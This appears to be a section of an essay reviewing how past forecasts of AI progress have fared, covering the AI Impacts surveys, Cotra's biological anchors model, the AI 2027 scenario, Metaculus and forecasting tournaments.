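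Almost nobody foresaw how quickly AI would make progress on unsolved mathematics problems. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, described in VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, researchers thought AI would need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from a mathematics institute. In the next survey, in December 2024, their median date was about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and mathematicians may need several years to validate the solution. Todd credits former Google head Eric Schmidt with one of the few predictions of such progress, made in July 2025. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's prediction "pure fantasy".

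Forecasters can learn from such misses. After the first year of his contest, Steinhardt published his own predictions of MATH and MMLU scores for the following summer. Both scores fell near the middle of his ranges.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy tried to calculate when AGI would arrive. Her biological anchors model estimates how much computing power it would take to train an AGI, and then how soon developers will have that much. She based the first estimate on comparisons with living things, or anchors. One anchor was the computing that a human brain does. Another was the computing done by all animal brains throughout evolution, or 10^45 operations. Developers had used about 10^23 to train GPT-3. A weighted average of the anchors gave a median date in the 2050s.

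In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander praises Cotra's Bio Anchors model for expecting AI to keep improving through more computing power, and for roughly predicting how much companies would spend on it. He thinks its date was about 20 years too late, mainly because it underestimated algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computing needed for a given result. Cotra assumed a rate of about 30% a year, but later measurements put it near 200%.

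The difference compounds quickly:

1.3^10 ≈ 14

3^10 ≈ 59,000

Ten years of better methods would make each unit of computing about 14 times as useful on Cotra's assumption, and about 59,000 times as useful on the newer measurements.

Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source measured how quickly the computing needed to match AlexNet's score at recognising images fell. It had halved about every 16 months, which would be a reduction by a factor of about 180 over ten years. She adjusted this downwards because she thought progress might be slower on a broader goal. Even without that adjustment, her estimate would have been far too low. Later research found that methods improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy.

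An analyst put newer figures for computing and algorithmic progress into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, and its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander finds this encouraging because correcting a couple of inputs was enough to produce a forecast that seems sensible six years later.

Others blame a different part of the model. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* argues that the hard part was estimating how much computing AGI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten suspected that she might have adjusted another number if her estimate of algorithmic progress had produced a date that sounded absurd in 2020. As evidence, the commenter noted that she later moved her forecast to 2040 by changing about five parts of the model, none of which was simply faster algorithmic progress. Alexander replied that she had found only one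 study suitable for estimating the rate of algorithmic progress, so she had little freedom to choose the number.

Neither side can settle the argument yet, because AGI hasn't arrived. Alexander is comparing a forecast of the 2050s with what informed people expect in 2026. If AGI comes in 2052, Cotra's original date will have been excellent and the corrected one badly wrong. Researchers could measure algorithmic progress within five years, however, so the error in that figure is the best-established result of the exercise.

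### AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and far surpasses people by the end of that year. Its authors have been checking it against events, and in 2026 they judged that the world had moved 70 to 90% as fast as the scenario, an assessment Todd cites.

AI 2027 appeared about 2.7 years before the end of 2027. At 90% of the scenario's pace, the events it placed at the end of that year would take 3.0 years and arrive in spring 2028. At 70%, they would take 3.9 years and arrive in early 2029. Kokotajlo and his colleagues had described the course of events they thought most likely, but their median dates were later, so a modest delay isn't much of a failure.

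Some things went faster than the scenario predicted. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Nobody has yet tested the scenario's most important assumption, that AI will make AI research accelerate sharply. Progress at a steady 80% of the predicted pace up to 2026 is weak evidence about whether that will happen. It mainly shows that the scenario extended the trends of early 2025 well.

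### Dates that moved

The joke that AGI is always 20 years away can be tested by measuring the slippage in repeated forecasts, as was done earlier for fusion. Good's forecasts fit the joke well. In 1962 he guessed that an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines, would begin in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine that far surpassed every human intellect in about 1994, give or take ten years. If he had the same event in mind, his date moved 16 years later in eight years, a slippage of 2.

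Since 2016, researchers' predicted dates for high-level machine intelligence have mostly moved earlier. AI Impacts has surveyed researchers about it four times, and in 2022 defined it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the years in which the researchers thought the chance of reaching it would be 50%.

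| Survey | Date | Slippage since the last survey |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | |
| 2022 | 2059 | −0.3 |
| 2023 | 2047 | −12 |
| Late 2024 | 2042 | −5 |

Between 2016 and 2024, the expected date in the AI surveys moved 19 years earlier, or about 2.4 years earlier per calendar year. The biggest change came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared. By contrast, the expected date for fusion moved later between 2002 and 2022.

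These surveys have several weaknesses. Only about 10% of the researchers invited in 2024 replied, and those at leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because their employers now publish less. Analysts also have to fit a curve to each person's few answers and then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

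The wording of the question affects the forecasts even more. AI Impacts asked some of the researchers about the full automation of labour instead, which it defines as when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. In 2024 the forecast was 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. This 56-year difference is almost three times as large as the change since 2016.

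Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, collects predictions of when the first general AI system will appear. Its definition has stayed fixed and requires, among other things, that the system can assemble a model car. In 2020 the forecasters put it about 50 years away. By the end of 2024 their median forecast had fallen to around 2031, but by July 2026 it had slipped to October 2032, a delay about as long as the time between those two forecasts.

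The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports later dates than Metaculus. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The report's definition requires AGI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, but not to build a car. Because Metaculus defines AGI differently, the gap between the dates is weak evidence of which group is more optimistic.

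Forecast dates that keep moving earlier don't prove that the latest one is right. If forecasters always made full use of their evidence, nobody could predict which way their dates would move next. Three moves in the same direction suggest that researchers were slow to respond to progress in AI, but three moves would all go the same way one time in four by chance alone.

### Benchmarks, products and unexplained breakthroughs

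Forecasters have the longest record on benchmarks, where they have usually underestimated progress since 2021. In the 2022 tournament, which covered climate, weapons and other subjects as well as AI, individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that extended the current trend and one that assumed no change. Their failure to beat the no-change rule must come from the other subjects, because that rule would have been badly wrong about AI scores. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, but still no better than extending the trend.

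Predictions about products and their effects have a more mixed record. Companies expected driverless cars too early. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but Todd notes that the two had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic growth. Outside AI, the tournament's experts expected machines to remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the machines removed 10,000. Large machines that companies have to build and pay for seem to arrive later than people expect, as fusion's history suggests.

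Forecasts of AI breakthroughs with no stated method have a very limited track record. Every dated forecast of AGI whose deadline has passed has failed, including the 15 in Armstrong and Sotala's data and those of the 59% of researchers who in 1972 expected it within 50 years. But these forecasts all concern one event, so their failures are not separate pieces of evidence that AGI isn't coming. Until AGI arrives, a forecast of it can only fail or remain open, so the record would look just as bad if AGI were one year away.

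Smaller breakthroughs provide a few more cases. Simon expected a computer chess champion in ten years, and it took 40. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs, guessed that a computer would need about ten more years to beat a top professional without a handicap. DeepMind's AlphaGo did it in two. AI reached gold-medal standard in the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, much earlier than most people in the 2022 tournament expected. OpenAI's claimed solution to a Millennium problem would be a fourth case if mathematicians confirm it.

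Three or four cases are too few for a base rate, and people remember these because they were surprising. They also come only from games and mathematics, where a computer can often check whether an answer is right, while there is no such test for whether an AI can learn as flexibly as a person.

The next forecast can be checked in 2030. The tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.
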